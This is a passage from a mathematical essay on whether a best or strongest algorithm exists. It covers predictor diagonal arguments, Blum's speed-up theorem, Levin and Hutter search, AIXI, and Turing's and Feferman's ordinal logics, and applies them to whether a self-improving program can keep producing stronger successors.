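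If *p* always guesses 0, for example, its defeating sequence is 111…. The rival guesses 1 until the first 0 appears, and guesses 0 from then on. It learns 111… without a mistake. On 000… it makes one mistake, where *p* makes none. It does not learn 0111…, because it copies *p* after the first bit.

The rival is only a small improvement on *p*. It eventually makes the same predictions as *p* on every sequence except the defeating one, so it learns exactly one more sequence. This is enough to prove that no predictor is the strongest, but few people would call the rival more intelligent.

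The construction needs no intuition, new data or luck. A short program can take the text of *p* and write the text of the rival, which is longer than *p* by only a fixed amount. The proof of premise 3 for predictors therefore weakens the conclusion that benjayk drew from it, because the proof gives an algorithm for finding the stronger algorithm. The program can also take the rival as its next input, though how far such a chain can go is a separate question. It cannot check that its input is a predictor, because no program can tell in every case whether another program always returns a guess.

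### What can anyone prove about strong predictors?

Legg also shows that some very strong predictors can't be proved to be strong. For every *n*, infinitely many statements of the form "this predictor learns every sequence with K up to *n*" are true. But any set of axioms that proves only true statements proves none of these once *n* is large enough.

The proof uses the size limit again. Suppose the axioms did prove such a statement for some large *n*. A program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the predictor. This program needs only a fixed amount of code and *n* itself. For *n* = 1,000,000, writing *n* takes about 20 bits, yet the program would print a predictor that needs about a million. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the limit sets in when *n* is around 1,000.

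This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Legg concludes that the search for very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. But the result concerns a predictor's absolute strength. It is still possible to prove that one predictor is stronger than another, as the argument for the rival above does. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) extends the difficulty to several standard models of machine learning, showing that no program can decide in every case whether a proposed class of patterns is learnable under them.

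Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) extend Putnam's challenge beyond sequences in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They ask whether a program could assign probabilities to all statements in a language rich enough for science, which they take to include at least arithmetic. If every true statement of arithmetic must get probability 1, no program can compute the probabilities, and no formula of arithmetic can even define them. This follows from Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

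Mercier and colleagues then relax the requirement, so that probability 1 is required only for statements provable from Peano's axioms. Suitable probabilities then exist, and a program can approach them by revising its estimates until they settle. But the program never signals that they have settled, and until then nobody can tell whether an estimate is too high or too low. A program still cannot compute the probabilities themselves. If it could, another program could go through the statements of arithmetic and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. This would produce a consistent theory that answers every question in arithmetic, and Gödel proved that no program can produce one.

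So no program is a perfect reasoner about arithmetic in this sense. This is not evidence that people do better, because the standard requires certainty about every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker standard as a next step, under which a reasoner who has learned A and that A implies B must be certain of B.

### Problems with no fastest program

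Predictors that learn the same sequences count as equally strong here, even if one takes a second and the other a century. If strength means speed instead, premise 3 is false for some problems and true for others. It is false for sorting a list by comparing two items at a time, because no method can beat the best known ones by more than a constant factor.

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, even approximately. According to his speed-up theorem, for any computable amount of speed-up, there is a problem for which every program has a rival that is faster by that amount on all but finitely many inputs. For example, some problem has a rival for every program such that when the program takes *N* steps on an input, the rival takes at most log₂ *N*, with finitely many exceptions. The rival has a faster rival of its own, and so on without end.

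The theorem can guarantee an endless series of faster programs because each program can have a longer list of exceptions, which are inputs on which it is no faster than the one before. The improvement on any particular input therefore soon stops. Without exceptions, a million steps would shrink to 20, then to 4, and soon to fewer than one, which is impossible.

The problems are also artificial. Blum constructed them for the proof, using a diagonal argument that rules out each program that would be too fast. Nobody has shown that an everyday problem such as multiplying numbers allows speed-ups of this kind.

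Another difference from the predictors is that, although a faster algorithm always exists for such a problem, Blum showed in 1971 that no program can take any algorithm for the problem and return one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. Blum's result is closer to what benjayk had in mind than the diagonal argument is, but it doesn't imply that anything non-algorithmic can find the faster programs.

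### Why the no-free-lunch theorems are different

People often cite David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no algorithm is best. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), the theorems show that if all problems of inductive reasoning are equally likely, all algorithms for solving them perform equally well on average. This is almost the opposite of the diagonal argument, which proves that every predictor has a stronger rival.

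Suppose the program that always guesses 0 and its rival each have to predict three bits, and all eight sequences from 000 to 111 are equally likely. On 111, the rival is right three times and the original program never. On 110, the rival is right twice and the original once. But the rival makes one fewer correct guess than the original on each of the four sequences that start with 0, and the two tie on 100 and 101. Over all eight sequences, each makes 12 correct guesses out of 24. Every other predictor would also make 12, because whatever bits have come so far, the next bit is 0 in half of the sequences that start that way and 1 in the other half.

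Treating all long sequences as equally likely assumes that the data come from coin tosses. Almost none of these sequences has a pattern, so there is nothing to learn. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some algorithms do better than others once the problems have more structure. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that suit only some circumstances, so its designers should ask which assumptions it makes. The stronger rival needs no assumption about which sequences are likely, because it learns everything the original learns regardless of their probabilities.

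## In what senses does a best algorithm exist?

Putnam ranks predictors by the sequences they learn, and on that ranking none is the best. People can also rank programs by what they can compute at all, how fast they run, or how much reward they collect on average. Premise 3, that no single algorithm is the most powerful, is false on some of these rankings, and on others it is true but does little to support benjayk's conclusion.

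### Universal machines

A universal Turing machine can run any program, so no program can compute anything that the machine cannot. In this sense, a laptop with unlimited memory and time would already be as powerful as any algorithm can be. Once a self-improving program can run any other program, further improvement cannot expand what it can compute, because it can already run all its successors.

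The diagonal argument does not rule out a universal machine. Let D be the program described earlier, which takes a number *k*, runs the *k*th program on a list with *k* as the input, and adds 1 to the answer. D cannot be on a list of programs that always finish, but a list of all programs includes it, say as number 17. Given the input 17, D has to run itself on 17 before it can add 1, so it never finishes. This is not a contradiction, because D never gives an answer that would have to equal itself plus 1. As Sterkenburg explains, a universal program is possible only because the list includes programs that may never finish.

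Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried the same escape for prediction. Their method assigns each sequence the probability that a universal machine will print it when fed random bits. It includes programs that stop printing at some point, and its predictions converge on every computable sequence. A program can approach the probability of any sequence from below by running more programs for longer. But the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can go up or down as both estimates rise. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program chooses that point, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again.

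### Is there a universal level of intelligence?

Someone has to give a universal machine the right program, whereas an intelligent machine would have to find it. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether learning has a similar universality, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Sceptics called this idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because for half a century every program meant to improve itself had eventually stopped improving.

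Hall separates the question of whether intelligence can keep increasing from whether human-level AI is possible. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI can build another, it does not follow that either can improve without limit. Speed is also a separate matter, since an AI that reads a book in one second might still be unable to learn anything that a person couldn't learn in a long enough life.

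Several of the arguments against a universal level generalise from known cases. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. People learn quickly as children and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. AM and EURISKO stalled, and so did genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. A more theoretical argument is that a learner fast enough to be useful must favour some patterns over others, which restricts what it can learn.

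On the other side, Hall points out that evolution also searches by building on what it has already built. If such searches always stalled, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Hall also argues that ever better approximations to Solomonoff's method exist, so no theorem can set a fixed ceiling on learning. But their existence doesn't show that one program could find them one after another.

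Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most convincing. An individual scientist forgets, dies and may cling to a wrong theory, but the community can try many different biases until one fits, and what it can learn has no apparent upper bound. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that universality is possible, but expects any takeoff to be slower than others have imagined, because it would need many AIs at the level of research scientists.

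This is weaker evidence than Hall suggests. A few centuries without an apparent limit do not show that no limit exists. The scientific community also has telescopes and laboratories, which a closed system lacks.

### Levin's universal search

Although Blum's theorem rules out a fastest program for some problems, Levin found a search method that is the fastest possible, up to a constant factor, for any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms it.

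Levin's method differs from the 3-SAT search described earlier only in how it divides the time among programs. A program of *l* bits gets a 2⁻ˡ share of the time, so a ten-bit program gets about one step in every 1,024. If an *l*-bit program would find and check the answer in *t* steps, the search takes at most 2ˡ × *t* steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simpler version that runs the programs in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on, so program *k* gets one step in every 2ᵏ.

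The factor is constant because it does not depend on the size of the problem. If the best factoring program has 100 bits, Levin's search takes at most about 10³⁰ times as long, whether the number it factors has ten digits or ten million. In practice, such a constant can matter more than the growth rate. Suppose program 100 on the list solves a problem in a million steps. The simple version of Levin's search may need about 10³⁶ steps, but plain dovetailing needs only about 5 × 10¹¹, even though its time grows with the square of the program's. Levin's method has the better guarantee only if program 100 needs more than about 10³⁰ steps.

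### The fastest and shortest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm uses proofs instead of checking answers, so it works for any problem with an exact specification. It starts from a program that solves the problem, however slowly, and does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program always gives the same answers as the original and stays within some time bound, it adds that program and its bound to a list.
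- It spends another 10% working out these time bounds for the input at hand, to find the program with the lowest.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far, first for 1 step, then from the beginning again for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

Let *p* be any program that has such a proof, and let *t*(*x*) be its time bound on the input *x*. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

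5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (the time needed to work out *t*(*x*)) + *c*

steps, where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. The 5 comes from the restarts. With doubling, all the runs together take at most 4 × *t*(*x*) steps, and these steps get only 80% of the time.

For example, the school method of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about 2*n*³ steps. Nobody knew in 2002 whether a method existed that takes only about *n*² log *n*. If there is one, and it can be proved to work and be that fast, Hutter's algorithm is already at most about five times slower than that method on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered it.

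The constants are enormous. Hutter's bound for *c* roughly doubles with every bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the bound exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. If *p* and the program for its time bound total 100 bits, *d* is about 5 × 10³¹. An algorithm that keeps its list of proofs needs those *c* steps only once, and Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could reduce *c*. But almost every speed-up that matters in practice falls within these constants, so the result leaves a self-improving program plenty of room to get faster.

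The result is consistent with Blum's theorem because Hutter's algorithm ignores programs that have no proof of correctness. Hutter's algorithm can solve the problem described earlier, for which any program that takes *N* steps has a rival that takes at most log₂ *N*, with finitely many exceptions. It therefore has such a rival itself. If there were a proof that the rival is correct, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find it. Its own time *N* would then be at most a constant multiple of log₂ *N*, plus another constant, which is impossible when *N* is large. So the rival is correct, but its correctness cannot be proved from the axioms. If someone added its correctness as a new axiom, the algorithm would find the proof, but the improved algorithm would have another rival whose correctness could not be proved from the new axioms.

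The axioms cannot prove Hutter's algorithm correct, because such a proof would also prove the axioms consistent, and Gödel showed that they cannot prove their own consistency.

The algorithm is also nearly as short as possible. If it starts from the shortest program that provably solves the problem, it is only a fixed amount longer than that program, and the same speed guarantee holds. Longer programs can therefore be faster only by the factor of 5 and a limited number of steps, provided that they have proofs and time bounds that are quick to work out.

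Hutter admits that the result does not help at all with poorly specified problems. "Become more intelligent" is poorly specified until somebody defines intelligence exactly.

### Average reward

Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. An environment can be any game or task, as long as a program can compute its probabilities and the total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's score is

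Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so every additional bit halves its weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20.

The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A higher score goes to an agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one, because it can use simple patterns almost anywhere.

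Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

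No agent can score above 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and no environment gives a total reward of more than 1. A chain of successors could still improve forever, but their gains could not add up to more than 1. At most 1,000 successors could gain 0.001 or more, and the rest would gain less.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers replacing a bounded score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), which goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. Hutter doubts that this rescaling would turn slow progress near the ceiling into a real explosion. But he accepts that tiny differences in score might decide which agent survives or gains power, as split seconds decide a race.

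### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weighted as in the score. For each possible action, it calculates the total reward it can expect across these environments if it acts as well as possible afterwards, then takes the action with the highest expected total.

No program can do this, because no program can compute K. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a program cannot even arrive at AIXI's choices by revising its guesses until they settle. A program can find an agent's choices this way if the agent may fall short of the best expected reward by a small margin, because the program then doesn't have to distinguish between actions of almost equal value.

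Ordinary programs can nevertheless score almost as well as AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter use a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. If everything after step *k* counts for less than 0.001 of the total, a program that stores AIXI's first *k* actions in a table scores within 0.001 of AIXI. The table needs an entry for every possible history, which means about 10¹⁵ entries for *k* = 50 if the environment can respond in two ways at each step. Such a table exists for every *k*, but there is no general method for filling it in.

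So premise 3 is true of programs on this ranking. No program reaches AIXI's score, and for every program, another comes closer. But a better program can outscore an AI by no more than the difference between that AI's score and AIXI's, so an AI that already scores close to AIXI has little to lose by being overtaken.

### How much depends on the reference machine?

K depends on the programming language, or more formally on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to K and at most a fixed number of errors to prediction. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for agents.

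Suppose an environment behaves normally as long as an agent follows some policy, such as always pressing the left button, but gives no reward ever again if the agent does anything else. If the reference machine gives this environment a very short program, AIXI assigns it a large weight. AIXI then expects to lose all future reward if it presses another button, so it never does, and never finds out that the loss would not happen. It abandons the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next bit whether or not its guess was right, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

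The resulting behaviour can be worse than random. If AIXI earns a reward for every bit it predicts correctly, a bad reference machine can make it stick to a policy that gets only one bit in three right, while tossing a coin would get half of them right.

The score can be just as misleading because it depends on the reference machine. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, we can choose a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to 0 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move. Changing the reference machine can therefore reverse the ranking of two programs in a chain.

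Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. One could require short translators between a machine's programs and those of a reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. This requirement may also exclude few machines. With a margin of 0.001, programs for the original machine need only ten extra bits to run on the rigged one, although translation in the other direction also has to include a description of the policy.

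*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that additional exploration can help AIXI overcome a bad starting point. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that exploring may require an agent to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. The agent can even meet one of the standard long-run guarantees by entering a trap, where every action is optimal because none makes any difference.

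### Could a ranking do without weights?

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another if "better" means doing at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one, a definition that avoids weights. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 forever for the second's. Another environment reverses these rewards. By this definition, then, an agent cannot improve itself even once.

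One predictor can be strictly stronger than another because a few extra mistakes do not count against it, but a single mistake by an agent can have permanent consequences.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes comparing two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and a rule decides which sets of environments win. With finitely many environments, Arrow's theorem on voting implies that a rule meeting some reasonable conditions always follows a single environment, the "dictator". That would be a poor test of intelligence, because an agent that ignores everything it sees can earn the same reward in one environment as any other agent by replaying that agent's actions. With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator exist, but nobody can write one down explicitly. Different rules can also rank agents differently,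 so the ranking still depends on which rule is chosen.

### Limits on length and time

If the length of programs is limited, improvement must eventually stop. There are fewer than 2ˡ⁺¹ programs of up to *l* bits, so a chain in which each program is stronger than the last must end, whatever the ranking. If the ranking gives every program a score, at least one program has the highest. Premise 3 is then false, except that several programs may tie for first place. The limit must also cover anything a program stores as it learns, because otherwise its memory could grow without limit. But for *l* = 1,000 there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs, which is too many for the count to help predict when a real chain would stop.

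Hutter's AIXI*tl* is an attempt to do as well as the best program within given limits on length and computation time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the basic idea, which is to run all programs of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps in each cycle and use the best output. AIXI*tl* compares the outputs using each program's estimate of its own future reward. A program with an inflated estimate could be selected over a better one, so AIXI*tl* first searches through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it then follows the program with the highest estimate.

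According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, each cycle of AIXI*tl* takes time proportional to 2ˡ × *t*. With *l* = 100 and one second for each program, that is about 4 × 10²² years per action. This greatly exceeds the time limit for its competitors, so AIXI*tl* is not itself the best program within that limit. AIXI*tl* also depends on the reference machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one that prevents it from taking any action.

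### Physical limits

Physics also limits the length and running time of real programs. Hutter distinguishes two ways computing power could grow until it reaches these limits. A fixed amount of matter could be made into ever more efficient computers, up to "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter. Or more and more matter could be made into computers, until all the matter within reach has been used.

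The second kind of growth is slow in the long run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that growth beyond the solar system is at best cubic. If computers spread outwards at a constant speed for 1,000 years, they would need another 260 years to double the volume they occupy, and more than 300 for the next doubling.

Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the Earth into computronium would still transform the world. But he argues that more computing is not the same as more intelligence. If everything in a simulated world ran faster by the same factor, the people in it would notice no difference. He considers an intelligence explosion implausible if the amount of computing is fixed, even with better algorithms. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and whether it is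 right depends on how far present algorithms are from the best that the same hardware could run.

Hutter uses games to show how a ceiling can matter in theory but not in practice. People can easily find a perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe, and one is also known for checkers. A perfect strategy for chess exists too, but no real computer could find it by searching every line of play to the end. Hutter thinks there may be enough matter in the universe for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player. A program can keep improving at such games without ever reaching the ceiling. No one knows how far people are below AIXI. Hutter doubts they are close, but says he cannot rule it out.

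A chain may also stop well below any of these limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best program of any kind that uses the same amount of computing. Two explosions that start from different kinds of program could therefore end at different levels. This could explain why benjayk's AI is overtaken without involving anything non-algorithmic, since the better seed could be a different kind of program.

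| Ranking | Does a best exist? | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can compute at all | Yes, any universal machine | Yes, given enough memory |
| Speed up to a constant factor, if answers are easy to check | Yes, Levin's search | Yes, but the factor may be 10³⁰ or more |
| Speed up to a factor of 5, among programs with proofs and quickly computed time bounds | Yes, Hutter's algorithm | Yes, but it may first need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps |
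| Average reward, among all agents | Yes, AIXI, for a given reference machine | No |
| Average reward, among programs | No, but some come as close to AIXI as desired | Does not apply |
| Average reward, with limits on length and time | Yes, for a given reference machine | Yes, but no general method is known to find it within the limits |

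## Can one fixed program keep producing stronger programs?

If we rank predictors by the sequences they learn, there is no best one, so a chain of ever-stronger predictors can always be extended. A fixed program, a loop of a few lines, can produce the whole chain, though this doesn't follow just from the lack of a best predictor. The loop's first steps are easy to work out by hand.

### A chain that climbs forever

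Let p₀ be the predictor that always guesses 0. The sequence 111… defeats it, because every guess is wrong. Each later predictor keeps a list of the sequences that defeated earlier predictors. It guesses the next bit of the earliest sequence on the list that matches the bits so far, or 0 if none matches.

The predictor p₁ has only 111… on its list. That sequence fits before any bits arrive, so p₁ predicts 1, and its defeating sequence starts with 0. This 0 rules out 111…, so p₁ predicts 0 from then on, and the rest of the defeating sequence is all 1s, giving 0111…. The next predictor, p₂, has both 111… and 0111… on its list. It predicts 1 at the start because of 111…, and 1 again after a 0 because of 0111…. After 00, nothing on the list fits, so it predicts 0 forever.

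| Predictor | Its list | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | empty | 111… |
| p₁ | 111… | 0111… |
| p₂ | 111…, 0111… | 00111… |
| p₃ | 111…, 0111…, 00111… | 000111… |

In general, the sequence of *n* zeros followed by endless 1s defeats pₙ. Every pₙ learns the *n* sequences on its list. It also learns every sequence with only finitely many 1s, because such a sequence eventually differs from every sequence on the list. The next predictor learns all of these sequences and the one that defeated pₙ, so it is stronger.

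A single fixed program can print the whole chain of predictors. It starts with an empty list and prints the predictor that uses that list. Then it adds to the list a program that runs this predictor and reverses each guess, prints the predictor that uses the longer list, and repeats. The program's code never changes, and it needs no data, randomness or outside help. Claim (a) is therefore true of this closed system, because it keeps producing stronger successors forever.

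A successor can make more mistakes than p₀ on some sequences. On 000…, p₀ makes none, but p₁₀₀₀ makes 1,000 because it tries every sequence on its list first. Finitely many extra mistakes don't matter under the definition of "stronger", but someone using these predictors might prefer p₀.

### A predictor above the whole chain

Let q be the predictor that guesses 1 if the bits so far are zero or more 0s followed by one or more 1s, and guesses 0 otherwise. On 000111…, it makes one mistake, at the first 1. If a sequence contains only finitely many 1s, either it has no 1s, and q always guesses 0, or a 0 eventually follows a 1, and q guesses 0 from then on. So q learns everything that any pₙ learns. It also learns the sequence that defeats pₙ, so it is stronger than every predictor in the chain.

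But q is not the strongest predictor either. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence that defeats it starts with 1. After seeing 1, q guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. After the bits 10, q always guesses 0, so the rest of the sequence is all 1s: 10111….

Even q is weaker than a simple program that guesses whichever bit has usually followed the last three bits. That program learns every sequence that ends in endless 0s or endless 1s, including 10111… and everything that q learns. It also learns 010101…, which q and the whole chain miss. An infinite series of improvements can therefore remain weaker than a program somebody could write in a few minutes.

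### Every computable chain has a ceiling

A cleverer loop would produce stronger programs faster, but there would still be a limit to their strength. Suppose a program prints an endless list of predictors, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another program can combine them into a single predictor, called the follower. The follower scores each predictor by adding its number on the list to the number of wrong guesses it would have made so far. It then copies the guess of the predictor with the lowest score, taking the earliest on the list if there is a tie.

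The follower learns every sequence that any predictor on the list learns. Suppose predictor 3 makes only two mistakes on some sequence. Its score never exceeds 5, so the follower never copies a predictor whose score is above 5, which rules out every predictor after the fifth. Whenever the follower is wrong, the predictor it copied is also wrong, and that predictor's score rises by one. Predictor 1 can therefore cause at most five of the follower's mistakes before its score passes 5, predictor 2 at most four, and so on. The follower makes at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 mistakes. In general, if predictor *m* makes *E* mistakes and *S* = *m* + *E*, the follower makes at most *S*(*S* + 1)/2.

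The follower always returns a guess. After *n* bits, predictor 1 has a score of at most *n* + 1, so the follower only has to check the first *n* + 1 predictors, and each of them always returns a guess.

Counting mistakes alone would not be enough. Suppose the sequence is 000…, predictor 1 gets only its first guess wrong, and every later predictor *k* guesses 0 for the first *k* bits and 1 afterwards. After *n* bits, predictor *n* has made no mistakes but will get the next bit wrong. A follower that counted only mistakes would copy predictor *n* at that point, so it would be wrong about every bit from the third onwards. Adding the predictor's number to its score prevents this, because a late predictor starts with a high score.

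Legg can use the simpler rule because he applies it to a finite list, the predictors shorter than *n* bits. Every predictor on the list fails to learn the sequence that his combined predictor fails to learn. So for every *n* there is a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn. For the same reason, any computable chain of predictors, however long, has a single sequence that every member fails to learn.

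Claim (b), that the successors eventually pass any level another program could reach, is therefore false for every closed system that prints only predictors. The follower is itself a program, and no member of the chain is stronger than it.

A closed program can pass every level only if some of the successors it prints don't work. For example, a program that prints all possible programs will print a predictor above any given level, but it will also print programs that never return a guess, and a follower would get stuck on the first of these.

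### Continuing past the first limit

The seed's author could respond by adding the follower, q, to the chain. For example, one loop could print p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and a second loop could start from q. The second loop's first new predictor would follow 10111… while that sequence fits, and copy q otherwise. The sequence 010111… defeats this predictor, 0010111… defeats the next, and so on. This second series has its own follower, which can start a third series.

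Mathematicians number such positions with ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite ones, so q is at position ω. The next ordinals are ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The ordinal ω·2 comes after all of these, ω·3 comes later, and ω², or ω·ω, comes after ω·n for every whole number n.

A program can use an infinite position only if it has a finite description of it. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) describes a simple system in which programs serve as these descriptions, or labels. The program "End", which prints nothing, stands for 0. A program that prints "End" stands for 1, a program that prints that program stands for 2, and so on. Any program that prints only labels is also a label, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose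 labels it prints. A short loop that prints the labels for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore stands for ω.

No program can print all of these labels and nothing else. If one did, it would itself be a label for an ordinal higher than any it printed, so its list would be incomplete. Any fixed program that prints only correct labels therefore stays below some ordinal that another program can label, even if it goes beyond the first limit.

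### Turing's climb through systems of axioms

Turing had studied a similar process in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), with axioms in place of predictors. One of his examples started from the system of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and added axioms at each stage, with labels for the infinite stages. He proved that no general method can recognise all the correct labels. If such a method existed, a program could use it to list them all. But the limit of the listed labels would give a correct label for a higher stage, and that label would be missing from the list.

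Yet for any true statement of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, the right label leads to a proof. A simplified version with Peano's axioms shows how. Suppose a program prints the axioms one at a time, and after each one checks whether the next even number, starting from 4, is the sum of two primes. If it finds a counterexample, it also prints the axiom 0 = 1. If we add the statement that the axioms this program prints are consistent, it follows that the program never prints 0 = 1, so there is no counterexample and Goldbach's conjecture is true.

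The proof takes a few lines, but it is useless, because nobody can tell whether the added statement is harmless or false without knowing whether the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the program prints only Peano's axioms, and the added statement is harmless. If the conjecture is false, the added statement is false too.

In Turing's version, the trick is in the label for stage ω, and the proof appears at stage ω + 1. He had hoped to reach deep theorems by using large ordinals with simple labels, but his version used small ordinals "expressed in a very complex and artificial way".

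Turing showed that excluding such tricks by requiring stages of the same height to prove the same theorems, whatever their labels, would defeat the purpose. With one kind of label, the infinite stages would prove no theorems of the kind he was studying that the finite stages had not already proved. With another kind, the stages from ω² upwards would add nothing to the stages below ω².

Turing divided mathematical reasoning into ingenuity, which arranges the steps of a proof, and intuition, which judges without conscious reasoning that something is true. Given enough time, a search through all possible proofs can replace ingenuity. In his system, intuition is then needed only to recognise correct labels. Recognising them is the most natural place in mathematics for benjayk's non-algorithmic order to act. But Turing described intuitive judgements as "often but by no means invariably correct",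 and a faculty that sometimes accepts incorrect labels does not achieve what his theorem proves impossible for a program.

### Feferman's theorem

Many statements of arithmetic are not of Goldbach's form. The twin prime conjecture states that for every number there is a larger prime *p* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If some number had no such pair above it, a search for one would never end, so no simple test of each number would reveal that this number is a counterexample.

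*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) explains how far the method extends. Turing conjectured that if each step adds, for every statement, the axiom "if the theory proves this, it is true", then every true statement of arithmetic has a label that leads to a proof of it. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman refuted this conjecture, but showed that a somewhat stronger step succeeds. For each property, this step adds a single axiom: for every number *x*, if the theory proves that *x* has the property, then *x* has it.

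Feferman's proof is difficult, and Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler ones. They construct a computable ordering from any statement of arithmetic. The ordering has no infinite descending sequence, and so represents an ordinal, exactly when the statement is true. Anyone who accepts the ordering as a label can then prove the statement by moving up it step by step. Choosing the label therefore amounts to assuming that the statement is true, as in Turing's theorem.

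The climb can also be short. With these orderings as labels, a climb of length at most ω + 1 is enough to prove the twin prime conjecture, if it is true. Every true statement of arithmetic has a proof below ω^ω, the first ordinal above every finite power of ω. Pakhomov and colleagues consider this a negative result because it means that height alone does not measure an axiom's strength. Height does reflect strength when the labels are natural.

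Feferman also proved that some paths through the labels lead to every truth of arithmetic, so the climber would not need a new label for each statement. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Even a program given the answer to every question in arithmetic could not compute one. Each step along the path is mechanical, but finding the path would require more knowledge than the climb could provide.

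### Post's creative sets

The mathematician Emil Post found the same pattern in lists of numbers. His construction in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944) is easiest to follow with numbered programs. Some programs eventually print their own number. A program can list all the programs that do this by running every program in parallel and recording each one that prints its own number.

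No program can list exactly those programs that never print their own number. Suppose program 57 prints only the numbers of such programs. If it printed 57, it would be printing its own number, so 57 would not belong on the list. Program 57 therefore never prints 57, which means that 57 does belong on the list and its list is incomplete.

Post called a set creative if a program can list its members and a computable rule can take any program that lists only non-members and find a non-member it misses. Here the rule is to take the program's own number. Someone can add 57 to the list, but the program that prints the longer list has its own number, say 902, which it misses. Alexander's labels work the same way, since a program that prints only labels is itself a label that it misses.

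The word "creative" expressed a view about people. Inference, a review of the sciences, quotes Post's 1941 remark that "the logical process is essentially creative", which he used to contrast mathematicians with machines. But the rule that finds the missing number is computable, so a machine can apply it too. The rule is guaranteed to work only if the original list contains no errors, and neither people nor machines have a known method for checking this in every case.

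### Von Neumann's threshold

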